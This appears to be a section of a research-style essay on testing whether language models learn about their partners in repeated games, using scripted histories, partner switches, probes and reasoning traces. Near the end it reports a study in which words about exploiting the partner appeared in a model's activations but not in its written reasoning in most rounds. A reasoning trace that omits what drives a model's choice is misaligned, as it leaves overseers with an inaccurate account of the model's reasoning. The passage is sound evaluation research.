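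Scripted opponents can rule out some kinds of learner. Affonso reports that Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 100% of the time with the script that always cooperates. A point-maximising learner would have defected at some stage, met no retaliation and kept defecting. These models never defected, either because they did not explore or because they were not maximising points.

The two remaining explanations are that the model follows a reaction rule close to tit-for-tat, or that it learns about its partner and cooperates if it judges the partner to be cooperative. Against a script that always cooperates or always defects, the partner's last move matches all its earlier ones, so from round 2 on either kind of model would make the same moves and reciprocate at the same high rate.

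The exceptions to the model's usual response could show whether it follows a fixed rule or weighs the partner's record. Opus 4.6 cooperated about eight times after a defection. If most of those moves followed a long stretch of cooperation by the partner, the model was weighing the record, but if they were scattered at random, they were noise around a fixed rule. Pooled rates don't show when the moves occurred, and eight would be too few to decide the question anyway. The evaluator has to script partners whose latest moves are the same but whose earlier moves differ.

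## Changing the history or the partner to test for learning

A language model gets information about earlier rounds only from its prompt, so an evaluator can write the desired sequence of moves there instead of waiting for a scripted partner to produce it.

### Writing the history

The evaluator writes two ten-round records in the format of a real game. The records differ only in the partner's moves before round 10. The evaluator gives the model each record many times, always in a fresh prompt, and asks for its move in round 11. Because the model makes only one choice per prompt, a small difference can't grow as it could in a live game, where one defection provokes another.

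Suppose there are two records in which the model cooperated in all ten rounds and the partner defected in round 10. In the good record, that was the partner's only defection. In the bad record, the partner also defected in six of the first nine rounds. Always cooperate and always defect each make the same move after both records. Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift defect after both, because they use only round 10. Grim trigger also defects after both, because each contains a defection. If the good record had none, grim trigger would cooperate after it and defect after the bad one, which would look like learning. A model that cooperates more often after the good record is following none of these five strategies.

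A model that plays differently after the two records may still be following a reaction rule with a longer memory. For example, the rule "cooperate if the partner cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds" would produce the same difference without any learning. If the model still plays differently when the records differ only before the last ten rounds, the evaluator can rule out that rule, but not a similar one that covers twenty rounds.

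It is more useful to vary what the record reveals about the partner while keeping the number of cooperative moves the same, as in this invented example:

| | Moves in rounds 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| The model, in both records | C C D D C C D D C C |
| Partner A | C C C D D C C D D C |
| Partner B | C D C C D D C C D C |

Both partners cooperated six times, and the last two rounds are the same in both records. But partner A copied the model's previous move every time, while partner B's moves were mostly unrelated to the model's. If the game is likely to continue, a learner should cooperate with A, who will cooperate in return, and defect against B. A rule that counts cooperative moves over the whole record treats the two partners alike. A rule that cooperates more after earning more would favour B, since the model earned 26 points against B and 24 against A under the first section's payoffs.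 Some long rule could still imitate the learner, but it would have to track how the partner responds, which is most of what learning about a partner involves.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *The Memory Curse*. They had copies of the same open model play each other for up to 500 rounds. One experiment used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. The models could see the last 80 rounds, but the researchers kept only the latest two and replaced the other 78 with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and it recovered less when they kept more of the real rounds. The length of the record can't explain the recovery, because it stayed at 80 rounds. A rule that uses only the last two rounds can't explain it either, because those rounds were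 unchanged.

The experiment doesn't establish that the model learned about its partner, though, because the invented rounds changed the model's own moves as well as the partner's. A model that continues whatever pattern it finds in its prompt would also have cooperated more. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar, that a long record fills the prompt with defections and the model then continues them. The games also went on after the replacement, so extra cooperation in one round gave both copies a more cooperative record in the next, and the measured effect includes this feedback.

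The same team varied how many past rounds seven open models could see. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds visible and 20.6% with 80, so its play depended on more than the last two rounds. Five of the other models cooperated at least 99.9% of the time at every history length from one round to 80. Their results reveal little about how they use history, because when two copies of a model almost never defect, each has almost nothing to learn from the other's moves.

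Comparing no history with some history is riskier. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 2.7% of the time when it saw no past rounds and 100.0% when it could see one. But in round 1 neither condition has any history to show, and to reach 100.0% the model must have cooperated in every first round of the one-round condition. The two prompts therefore probably differed in more than the history they showed.

In October 2026, *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, tested single decisions after written histories in seven families of open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers wrote seven histories and showed the models the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of each, or no history. Two of the 40-round histories suit this test well. In one, the model cooperates alone for all 40 rounds. In the other, everyone cooperates for 20 rounds and then the model cooperates alone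 for 20. The two differ only in whether anyone else cooperated in the first 20 rounds. If a model chose differently after them, that would rule out every reaction rule with a memory of 20 rounds or less. However, the main results average over all the histories, because the study was about how the prospect of future rounds changes the decision.

The team took records from real public goods games, in which players decide whether to contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared equally, and either showed them to the models or hid them. When the team told the models that the game would probably continue, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points in models fine-tuned on demonstrations and by 22 points in models with further training on preferences or rewards. When it told them that this was the last round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points. Withholding earns more in a last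 round whatever the partners are like, so a learner that maximises its payoff has no use for the records. A last-round reduction therefore suggests that the models either follow a reaction rule that ignores the round number or prefer to repay partners in kind. The evidence is thin because results varied widely across the seven model families, and the two last-round averages are only about 1.9 and 1.0 standard errors from zero.

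### Switching the partner's strategy in the middle of a game

In a written history, the model is shown moves it supposedly made but never chose. A live game avoids that problem, and the evaluator can still control the partner's moves by using a script that cooperates for a number of rounds and then defects for the rest of the game. A model with an unconditional tendency won't change its behaviour when the partner does. For any other model, the evaluator counts how many defections the model sees before it defects, and checks whether that number depends on how long the partner had cooperated.

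| Player | Defections needed after 5 cooperative rounds | After 20 cooperative rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Ten-round rule: defect if more than half of the partner's last ten moves were defections | 6 | 6 |
| Learner that assumes partners never change | 6 | 21 |
| Learner that expects partners to change type in one round out of 20 | 2 | 2 |

Both learners in this invented example consider the two types of partner from the first section, who cooperate 90% and 10% of the time. The learners start with even odds and cooperate until the uncooperative type becomes more likely. Each cooperative move by the partner multiplies the odds of the cooperative type by nine, and each defection divides them by nine. A learner that assumes partners never change therefore stops cooperating once it has seen one more defection than cooperative moves.

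If a longer cooperative phase means the partner must defect more times before the model does, the evaluator can exclude any rule whose memory is shorter than that phase. The partner has to switch late enough to separate the ten-round rule from the learner that assumes no change, because after only five cooperative rounds both start defecting after the partner's sixth defection. If the number of defections doesn't rise, the model may still be learning. A model that always defects after two defections may be following a two-round rule, or it may have learned about its partner while allowing for the chance that partners change.

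Switching in the other direction, from defection to cooperation, would show whether Affonso's "grudge-holders" play more like tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

Singh and colleagues ran a single-switch experiment in September 2025, with language models they do not name. When a cooperative script changed to defection, the models' cooperation immediately fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. When the script changed to a mixture of cooperation and defection, the models' cooperation swung by about 5% in either direction before settling. The researchers also compared their best-performing model with ten people:

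| | Rounds to adapt, opponent never switches | Rounds to adapt, opponent switches once | Cooperation after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.1 | 3.7 | 66.8% |
| People | 3.2 | 5.4 | 62.3% |

The model and the people also needed a few rounds to adapt to opponents that never changed, so the switch explains only part of the adaptation time. It added 1.6 rounds for the model and 2.2 for people, a small difference given only ten human participants.

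The pattern after the switch to defection is also hard to read as learning. Singh and colleagues suggest the models discover that defection is now the best reply. But a model that had discovered this would cooperate less and less with a partner who keeps defecting, and these models' cooperation fell by 20% and then went back up. The fall is also small compared with that of tit-for-tat, which would go from full cooperation to none in a single round.

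Singh and colleagues contradict themselves on how the models compare with people. They write in the abstract that the models match or surpass human adaptability, but in the list of contributions they write that the models adapt worse than humans. They also write that people cooperated more after the switch, but their table shows people cooperating less. The table lists a payoff of 4.01 points per round for a player who cooperates in 66.8% of rounds, but under the stated payoffs that player could earn at most 3.66. The payoff and cooperation columns may cover different parts of the game. Even if the adaptation times are right, they don't show whether the model was learning, because Singh and colleagues do not report varying the length of the phase before the switch.

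Before-and-after averages can also hide how a model adjusts. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), copies of Llama-3.3-70B played personas with different attitudes to risk. Each copy first made 120 choices alone, trading a higher reward against a higher risk of loss, and then 60 with a partner. The bolder and the more cautious member of each pair moved towards each other, as people did in the same task. But people moved more when they were further from their partner, and they responded to the partner's latest move. The models' response to distance was about a fifth as strong, and Okada and colleagues detected no response to the partner's latest move. An evaluator who compared only the two averages would have concluded that models and people adapt in much the same way.

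### Keeping the partner or announcing a new one

A model that learns about its partner should respond differently to a record of that partner's play than to a record of somebody else's. To test this, the evaluator shows the model a good or bad record, then adds a sentence saying either that the game continues with the same player or that a new player takes over. The record stays in the prompt in both cases. The chance of further rounds must also be the same, and the new player must stay for all of them, because otherwise the announcement would change the value of cooperating as well as the partner's identity. Both versions should describe the player in equally neutral terms, since telling a model that its partner resembles it can affect cooperation by itself.

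The following numbers are invented. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the model cooperates in the next round.

| | After a good record | After a bad record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Declared new partner | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The record changes cooperation by 0.30 when the partner stays the same and by 0.08 when the partner is new. The 0.08 is general carry-over, which affects how the model behaves towards anyone. It might come from continuing the pattern in the prompt or from reasonably inferring what players in this setting are usually like. Subtracting 0.08 from 0.30 gives 0.22 as the estimate of partner-specific learning.

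If the model has an unconditional tendency, both numbers should be zero. If it follows a reaction rule that treats the record the same way for every partner, the partner-specific part should be zero, however long the rule's memory. This makes the design a stronger test than a written history alone. However, a fixed rule can still produce a partner-specific part if it reacts to the record but ignores it when the partner is new. The evaluator can test for such a rule by varying how much evidence the record contains. The partner-specific part should grow as informative rounds accumulate if the model is learning, but stay the same if it follows a rule that uses only the latest few rounds.

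The estimate combines four proportions, so it needs more runs than a single cooperation rate. If each run provides one decision and each cell has *n* runs, the standard error is

√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28) / *n*] = √(0.6916 / *n*)

With 50 runs per cell, the standard error is about 0.12 and the 95% confidence interval around 0.22 runs from −0.01 to 0.45, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that there is no partner learning. With 200 runs per cell, the standard error falls to about 0.06 and the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.34. General carry-over is harder to establish because it is smaller. Its interval just includes zero even with 200 runs per cell, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 440 runs per cell.

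These calculations assume that runs vary independently. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time, so the evaluator needs many different good and bad records rather than repeated runs of the same two. If the payoffs lead the model to cooperate with nearly every new partner, a good record can't raise the rate much further. This ceiling can make general carry-over look smaller, and partner learning look larger, than they are.

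### Fixed and changing partners in experiments with people

Experimental economists have long compared people who keep the same partner with people who meet a stranger in each round. This comparison does not isolate learning, because changing the partner also removes the prospect of playing that partner again. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) studied 169 volunteers in fixed and shuffled groups. The results were ambiguous in a way that evaluators of language models also face, because the volunteers' moves fitted both a noisy version of grim trigger and a gradual switch from conditional cooperation to defection through learning.

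Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, had 92 people play 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 96 play 100 rounds with shuffled partners. Participants in both groups saw the previous round's moves, even when they had a new partner. Afterwards, 80% of those with fixed partners said the other player's last move had influenced them, compared with 52% of those with shuffled partners. Of the 92 people with fixed partners, 30 ended up mostly in mutual cooperation, 30 ended up mostly in mutual defection, and 32 had mixed experiences. Many were still trying out strategies in the first 25 rounds, so the ten-round games common in language-model research would have been too short to show much of this.

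*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, by Gao and Raffo (October 2026), uses these people as its human baseline. They cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones, as reported in the first section. Most of the five small open models did not show a similar fall. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated 100% of the time in both conditions, Gemma 7B fell from 93% to 88%, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more with shuffled partners, with Phi Mini MoE rising from 28% to 50%.

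Gao and Raffo conclude that several models have strong default tendencies towards cooperation. Their design can't establish this, because the shuffled condition changed several things at once:

- The prompt announced that the opponent would change from round to round.
- The prompt no longer included a history of play with the opponent.
- The other player was now an agent without memory, which could not respond to earlier moves.
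- There was no future with any one opponent.

Phi's increase could come from any of these. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people with shuffled partners still saw the previous round's moves. Even in the fixed condition, the prompt presented the history as "for reference only, not a rule to follow", which may have discouraged the models from using it.

Qwen earned 300 points in both conditions, or 3 in each of 100 rounds, so its opponents never defected. We therefore can't tell from its perfect cooperation whether it cooperates unconditionally, follows a reaction rule, or is learning cautiously.

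Gao and Raffo did no statistical tests because, they say, the data did not meet the assumptions of the tests they had considered. They ran one 100-round game per model in each condition and left independent runs to future work. Phi's rise of 22 points would be more than three standard errors if its 100 rounds were independent, but rounds within a game are not. In the human experiment, the outcomes of the 46 fixed pairs ranged from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With only one pair per model, we can't tell whether 28% is typical of Phi or particular to that game.

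### Stronger models with changing partners

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) found that changing partners lowered the gains from cooperation. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with an 80% chance of another round. In one condition they kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. In another they met new partners every round and saw what those partners had recently done with others. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 the payoff if everybody cooperates, the models averaged 0.59 with the same partners and 0.32 with changing ones. The average with changing partners was 0.23 when the models also saw how those partners' own partners had behaved earlier.

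Unlike Gao and Raffo's models, these models still had evidence about each new partner, so a lack of information is a less likely explanation for the drop. The models could still be reacting to the partner's departure after every round. People don't always react this way. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues in which people tended to give more when a third person, rather than the recipient, would reciprocate.

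A model's first-round move can't be a response to what its partners did, because it has not yet seen any of their moves. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of a three-player public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, even when they were going to keep the same partners. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money, and the lower claimant receives a bonus at the other's expense. These first-round defections reflect either an unconditional tendency to defect or pessimistic expectations about partners in general. They also give the partners a reason to defect in round 2.

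In Tewolde and colleagues' condition with changing partners, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. A learner that takes past cooperation as a good sign should do the opposite. The models did use the records, however, since they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

One possible reason is timing, since partners without a record appear only in the first round. By the time a model meets a partner with a good record, it may have met several defectors and become more pessimistic about everyone. The model may also take a good record as a sign that the partner is easy to exploit, especially if that partner will be gone in the next round. An evaluator could separate these explanations by fixing the round number and the model's past experience, and changing only the new partner's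 record.

*CoopEval* also offers a way to reduce the number of runs. Its models gave a probability for each move, and the software used these to draw a move at random. Analysing the stated probabilities instead of the drawn moves removes the noise of the draw from each cell of the two-by-two design. However, asking for probabilities can change behaviour. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one move was best but still spread its probability over several moves to stay unpredictable.

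### Taking the partner into a different game

Changing the game can show whether a model has learned about its partner or is following a rule tied to the original game. The evaluator has the model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a cooperative or a hostile script, then announces one round of a different game, with new names for the moves. If the model has formed an estimate of its partner, it can use that estimate to choose its move in the new game. A rule such as "copy the partner's last move" can't determine that choice, because the move it would copy doesn't exist in the new game.

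A stag hunt is a good choice for the second game. A player who hunts stag earns 4 points if the partner does too and nothing otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always earns 3. A player trying to maximise its points should hunt stag only if it thinks the partner is more than 75% likely to do the same. Its move therefore depends on what it expects of the partner, even though no further round will follow. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma wouldn't work, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does.

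The evaluator still needs to compare the model's play with the same partner and with one declared to be new, because dispositions can also carry over between games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game alone. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rose from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma. The training contained nothing about the partners it would meet. A model that cooperates with the same partner in two games may therefore just have a cooperative disposition. The evidence for partner learning is that the cooperative and hostile scripts lead to different first moves in the stag hunt, and that this difference shrinks when the partner is new.

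A model that follows a broad rule such as "be kind to anyone who has been kind to you, whatever the game" would also pass this test. But to apply the rule, the model has to summarise the partner's past behaviour in a form that makes sense in another game, and such a summary is close to an estimate of what the partner is like.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned about its partner but misunderstood the new game. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly had trouble choosing the better outcome in a stag hunt. Before running the test, the evaluator should tell the model outright that its partner will hunt stag and check that the model hunts stag too.

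## Measuring what the model believes about its partner

The tests so far look for learning in the model's moves. An evaluator can also ask the model what it expects from its partner, or look for that expectation in the model's internal activity. This is worth the extra work because models with very different beliefs about their partners can make the same moves and get the same score.

### From the history to the payoff

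In October 2026, Xie and colleagues tested language models in repeated hide-and-seek. In each round, two players simultaneously choose one of two places. The seeker gains a point if the places match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Suppose the hider has a 55% chance of going left. A seeker who estimates that chance at 51% goes left, and so does one who estimates it at 99%, so they earn the same score although the second estimate is badly wrong. A seeker who estimates it at 49% is much closer to the truth than the one who estimates 99%, but goes right, where the hider is less likely to be.

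Xie and colleagues set out the steps between what a model sees and what it earns as a chain:

history → forecast of the partner's move → best response → action → payoff

As the first section noted, a model can earn a good payoff without making a forecast at all.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response depends on how the partner will react later. The evaluator therefore needs to measure what the model believes about the partner's strategy, not just its forecast of the partner's next move.

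| Method | Link it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a forecast after a fixed history and compare it with the partner's true probabilities | History to forecast | Whether the model makes a forecast when nobody asks |
| Put the correct belief in the prompt | Forecast to action | Whether the model could have worked out the belief itself |
| Compare the model's move with the best response to its own forecast | Forecast to action | Whether the forecast is accurate |
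| Read the belief from the model's internal activity | History to forecast | Whether the model uses what the evaluator finds there |

### Asking for a prediction

An early demonstration used the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option. One player gets 10 points from the first option and 7 from the second, and the other gets the reverse. People often take turns. In their 2023 preprint, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a script that alternated between the options. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that gave it more points, so the two matched in only half the rounds.

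The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the script's next move. It predicted correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when they presented the game as one between two other players. GPT-4 could therefore recognise the pattern, but it didn't play accordingly. When the researchers had it state a prediction before choosing, GPT-4 began to alternate too, from round 6 in the preprint and from round 5 in the version published in 2025.

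For the published version, Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the step improved coordination and raised people's average score by about 0.7 points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but had no detectable effect on people's scores.

The effect on GPT-4 has two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have been making the forecast all along but not using it until the prompt put the forecast into the text from which it chose its move. Or it may have made no forecast until asked for one. Its moves without the question would be the same either way.

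Asking a model about its partner can also make it play worse. Xie and colleagues compared prompts that requested only a move with longer prompts that first requested an estimate of the partner's strategy, a prediction and the best reply. Against their most sophisticated standard opponent, GPT-5.4 scored 9.0 points more per 50-round match as hider with the longer prompt (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). As seeker it scored 1.7 more, which could be chance. Qwen2.5-32B, playing against win-stay lose-shift, scored 27 points fewer as seeker and 32 fewer as hider with the longer prompt. Some of the Qwen prompts also differed in wording, so the format may not account for the whole loss. Still, an evaluator who inserts a question before each move can't assume that the model plays as it would have without the question.

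Asking for the prediction after the move keeps the question from influencing the move in that round. *EpiAgent* (2026), a self-play method for language-model agents, has the model predict the opponent's next move after it has stated a belief and chosen its action. The action can still influence the prediction, however. A cleaner solution is to ask the question in a separate copy of the prompt and discard the answer, so that neither can affect any move in the game. Even then, the answer doesn't show that the model held the belief before the evaluator asked.

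Written reasoning is not proof either. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote down a prediction and then what it considered the best reply. It named the correct reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 rounds as hider but only 394 as seeker, fewer than guessing would have given.

### Better play without accurate forecasts

To score a forecast, the evaluator needs to know what the partner was going to do. The main opponents in Xie and colleagues' experiments were learning programs with known update rules. The simplest estimates how often the model chooses each place. The second assumes the model learns in that same way and predicts its choice accordingly, and the third reasons one step further. In every round, the researchers could read off the probability of the program's next move and the program's prediction of the model's move.

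The model's forecasts were scored on fixed, prerecorded histories because, in a live game, a model's own moves change the evidence it sees next, so two models would be forecasting from different records. The score was the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gap between forecast and truth. Its square root gives a typical error in percentage points. The natural baseline is the error from answering 50% every time.

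The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of the best reply to each opponent. Against the most sophisticated opponent it trained on, the model's average payoff rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. It went from winning about 36% of rounds to winning about half. A player who flips a coin also wins half the rounds in this game, whatever the partner does, so a model that had only become harder to predict would show nearly the same improvement.

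A second version, which was also trained to write out the partner's strategy and next move, played better in both roles too. The researchers tested its forecasts on only six histories. Its typical error for the partner's next move was 36 points, down from 41 before training but much worse than the 23 points from always answering 50%. Within a match, its forecasts also tended to fall when the true probability rose. The researchers inferred the forecasts from the model's relative confidence in two answers, which may exaggerate its certainty, but exaggeration alone would not make the forecasts move in the wrong direction.

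Training on the true probabilities worked much better, at least when the prompt described the partner. With the opponent's type and settings in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's typical error fell from 28 points to 10; always answering 50% would give an error of 24. On a fresh set of matches, the trained model's error was 11 points with the description and 23 without it. The model had learned to apply a description of its partner more than to recognise the partner from its moves. Further training with the description missing from half the examples reduced the error without it to 18 points, compared with 22 for a model that always had the description in training. Forecasts improved for the two more sophisticated opponents but got worse for the simplest one.

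Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for keeping its prediction, stated best reply and final move consistent didn't make its predictions accurate. After one round of reinforcement learning, the three agreed more than 99% of the time, but the predictions were still worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

### Supplying the correct belief

Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.4, the only frontier model in the study, to compare more clearly how well a model works out a belief with how well it uses one. They first gave it the opponent's exact update rules, and it calculated the opponent's next-move probability to within 0.1 percentage points in 52 of 54 cases, so arithmetic was not the obstacle.

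When GPT-5.4 was not given the rules, its forecasts were typically off by about 25 points over 24 matches. Asking it to also report what the opponent expected made no reliable difference. A small predictor was off by 14 points using the same histories, so they contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. However, the predictor had the advantage of being trained on similar matches against these opponents.

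GPT-5.4's reports of what the opponent expected were off by 16 points, while a constant guess of 50% was off by 11. This comparison makes the reports look less useful than they are. The opponent's expectation usually stays close to 50%, so a report that moves in the right direction but too far can have a larger error than the constant. If the true expectation is 55%, a report of 70% is off by 15 points and the constant by only 5, but the seeker can learn which way to go only from the report.

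The team then took 54 decisions from six matches and replaced GPT-5.4's own report with the opponent's actual expectation. With this change, the model chose the best move 52 times instead of 36. On average, it lost 0.19 fewer points per round to mistakes (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.27).

Any number in the prompt might have changed GPT-5.4's play, so the researchers also gave it expectations taken from other matches. It scored 0.30 points per round less with these than with the correct ones, so it was responding to the content of the belief and not just its presence. It could have done so with a rule as simple as "if the opponent expects left, go right", so the experiment tests only the later links of the chain.

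GPT-4 also acted on information about its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Akata and colleagues told it that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the most against such a partner. This is weaker evidence than GPT-5.4's improvement, because GPT-4 already tended to defect after a single defection.

### Reading beliefs without asking

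A language model converts its prompt into lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a word. An evaluator with access to them can fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts some fact about the game. If the probe also works on games it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about that fact. Probing avoids asking the model what it believes, which could create the belief the evaluator is trying to measure.

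Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, fitted such probes to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-player games with random payoffs, a simplified poker and a word game in which one player hides its identity. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model chose its move, and separately asked the model about five hidden facts. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers on four of them, including the partner's strategy and an opponent's card. The exception was the secret word in the word game, for which they used a cruder method instead of a fitted probe.

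The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled games and the model got no practice. In the repeated games, the partner chose between two moves with a fixed probability, and every value from 0% to 100% was equally likely. If the partner has played A three times out of three, the best average estimate of its probability of playing A is 80%, which a probe can learn to give from its training games. But the model was asked for the partner's "most likely" policy, which is to play A 100% of the time. This difference may explain some of the gap between internal and stated beliefs.

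The probe might also be doing the inference itself, using a record of play that the model merely stores. Sobotka and colleagues tested for this by fitting an equally simple predictor to the raw moves and payoffs. It did nearly as well as the probe at identifying the partner's fixed strategy, so in that case the probe may just be counting moves stored in the activations. A harder task was to identify which of two described types the partner belonged to. The simple predictor did no better than chance on this task, while the probe did clearly better. The task requires comparing the moves with both descriptions, which a weighted sum of the raw record can't do, so the model must have done part of the inference.

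Sobotka and colleagues also checked, over 800 games, whether these beliefs changed in each round as Bayes' rule requires. Under that rule, a given move should change the odds between two types of partner by the same factor, whether it comes early or late in the game. Llama's changes were about the right size in early rounds but later became too small. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct changes in the models' internal beliefs was below half its initial value. Stated beliefs drifted too, so the probes can't be the only cause. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, deteriorated more slowly.

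A model with this drift would be slow to detect a change in its partner's strategy late in a game. An evaluator running the switching test from the previous section could mistake this slow learning for a fixed rule.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use when it chooses, so the direct test is to change the belief and see whether the move changes. Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations to push the model towards a different belief about its partner. In about 70% of trials in the repeated games, this brought the model's choices closer to those it makes when that belief is true, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The belief therefore has some influence on the move, but not much, though the probe may have captured only part of what the model uses.

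The team's main evidence avoids that problem because it leaves the activations alone. They calculated what the model would have earned by playing the best response to the belief the probe read. This would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That percentage is a poor measure of the difference in earnings, since any chance of choosing the worse move counts as a loss for the model. A more useful measure is the share of the possible improvement over random play. Llama achieved 34% of it, and best responses to its decoded belief would have captured 96% of the rest.

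Part of that shortfall may be due to the prompt, which described all players as wanting to maximise their points and said they might adapt their strategies. In fact, the partner chose at random with fixed probabilities. A model that believed the prompt had reason not to rely on past frequencies. The team also found that Llama often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. The prompt can't explain this difference, because no belief about the partner justifies preferring one letter.

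Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4 had done better with supplied beliefs, but it is a stronger model and received the true values. Stronger models also seem to convert their beliefs into moves more reliably. GPT-5.4 mini would have improved its expected payoff by best responding to its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, and in 28.1% of games with three.

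### Following a belief through a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so an evaluator can track how their beliefs form. In November 2026, Tirapongprasert and colleagues did this with one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It played 250 Prisoner's Dilemmas of thirty rounds, 50 against each of five scripted strategies. The researchers cut off a copy of the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies is the partner using, and will you cooperate or defect? They recorded the probability of each answer and kept the answers out of the game.

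The table shows the results from before the model started writing and after it finished. The best move is to cooperate with tit-for-tat, and to cooperate with grim trigger until the first defection. In all other cases, the best move is to defect.

| Partner | Correct partner named: before | After | Probability of the best move: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
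| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model's belief about its partner usually settled before its decision to cooperate or defect. The belief reached its final value 29% of the way through the text against partners who always defected, 40% against those who always cooperated, and 88% against tit-for-tat. The decision settled at about 98% in every case. For all five partners, changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the decision better than the reverse.

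One would expect this order if the belief guides the move, but the wording of the prompt is a simpler explanation. The instruction to "think step by step about what your opponent is likely to do" came before any mention of choosing an action. A model that follows instructions will discuss the partner first whether or not the discussion affects its choice. Because of that instruction, the experiment also can't show whether the model would have thought about its partner unprompted. And the belief question listed five strategies that the game prompt never mentioned, so the model may have had a vaguer impression that it fitted to one of them.

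To check whether the written reasoning mattered, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for the following sentences changed. In a game against an unconditional cooperator, deleting the sentence in which the model noted its partner's consistent cooperation changed its predictions for the later sentences in which it settled on a belief about the partner. This is evidence that earlier reasoning influenced later reasoning, but it does not show that the belief influenced the final move.

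The written text may also leave things out. The team used a technique that translates activations into the words the model is disposed to produce. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the activations 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote anything similar. In 74% of rounds across all the games, words about exploitation appeared in the activations but never in the text. The threshold was generous, since a word counted if it was among the top twenty candidates at any point in the reasoning.

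### How tit-for-tat came to look like constant defection

Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made the model's play worse. The average probability it gave to the correct strategy fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. The model was confusing tit-for-tat with constant defection, as described in the first section. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that in 95% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

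After a run of mutual defection, a player can reasonably doubt its partner, but continuing to defect is harder to justify. The player can cooperate once, defect in the next round and watch what the partner does in that round. If the partner always defects, the player loses one point by trying this. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the trial leads back to cooperation and gains about 3.6 points more than defecting for the rest of the game, given the 70% chance of another round. If these are the only two possibilities, the trial raises the player's expected score whenever the probability of tit-for-tat is above 1 / (1 + 3.6), or about 22%.

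The model's average of 43% is well above that, but it combines two groups of games. In one, the model was fairly sure its partner was playing tit-for-tat. In the other, it had nearly ruled that out, and its defections followed from that belief. Its mistake was becoming so certain on evidence that couldn't distinguish the two partners.

### When belief and play come apart

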